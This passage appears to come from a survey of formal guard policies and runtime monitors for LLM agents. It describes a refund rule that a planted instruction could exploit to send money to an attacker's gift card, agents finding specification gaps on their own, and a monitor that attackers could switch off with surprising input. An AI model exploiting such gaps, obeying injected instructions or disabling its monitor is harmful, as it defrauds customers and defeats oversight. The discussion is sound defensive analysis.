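A rule enforced at an interface only approximates what people care about. One of the shop's policies allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version that Kamath and colleagues publish accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", and doesn't check who owns the card. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks ownership, an agent could send the money to a thief's gift card without violating the rule. The danger is realistic, since the main example in *LEANGUARD* is an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent use an attacker's gift card.

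A capable agent may also find such gaps on its own while pursuing its task. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that specifications for strong planners may need to be highly accurate. AI can help write and criticise specifications, but a person still has to judge whether they express the right requirement. A check like the one in *Tether* would expose the gift-card error only if somebody thought to state that refunds must stay with the customer.

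### When refusing is not safe

For most office tasks, refusing a call and passing the case to a person is a reasonable fallback. When an agent using Agent-C could not send a refund to the account a customer demanded, it referred the case to a human. But in the travel example, stopping after the charge leaves the customer without a ticket or the money. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Such tasks need a tested way to undo completed steps, which serves as the backup controller. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so they have to be checked beforehand.

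JSC lifts all restrictions when its model of the environment fails. This would be dangerous for a language-model agent that reads emails and web pages, because attackers can write some of what it reads. If a surprising enough message could switch off the controller monitor, attackers would learn to send such messages.
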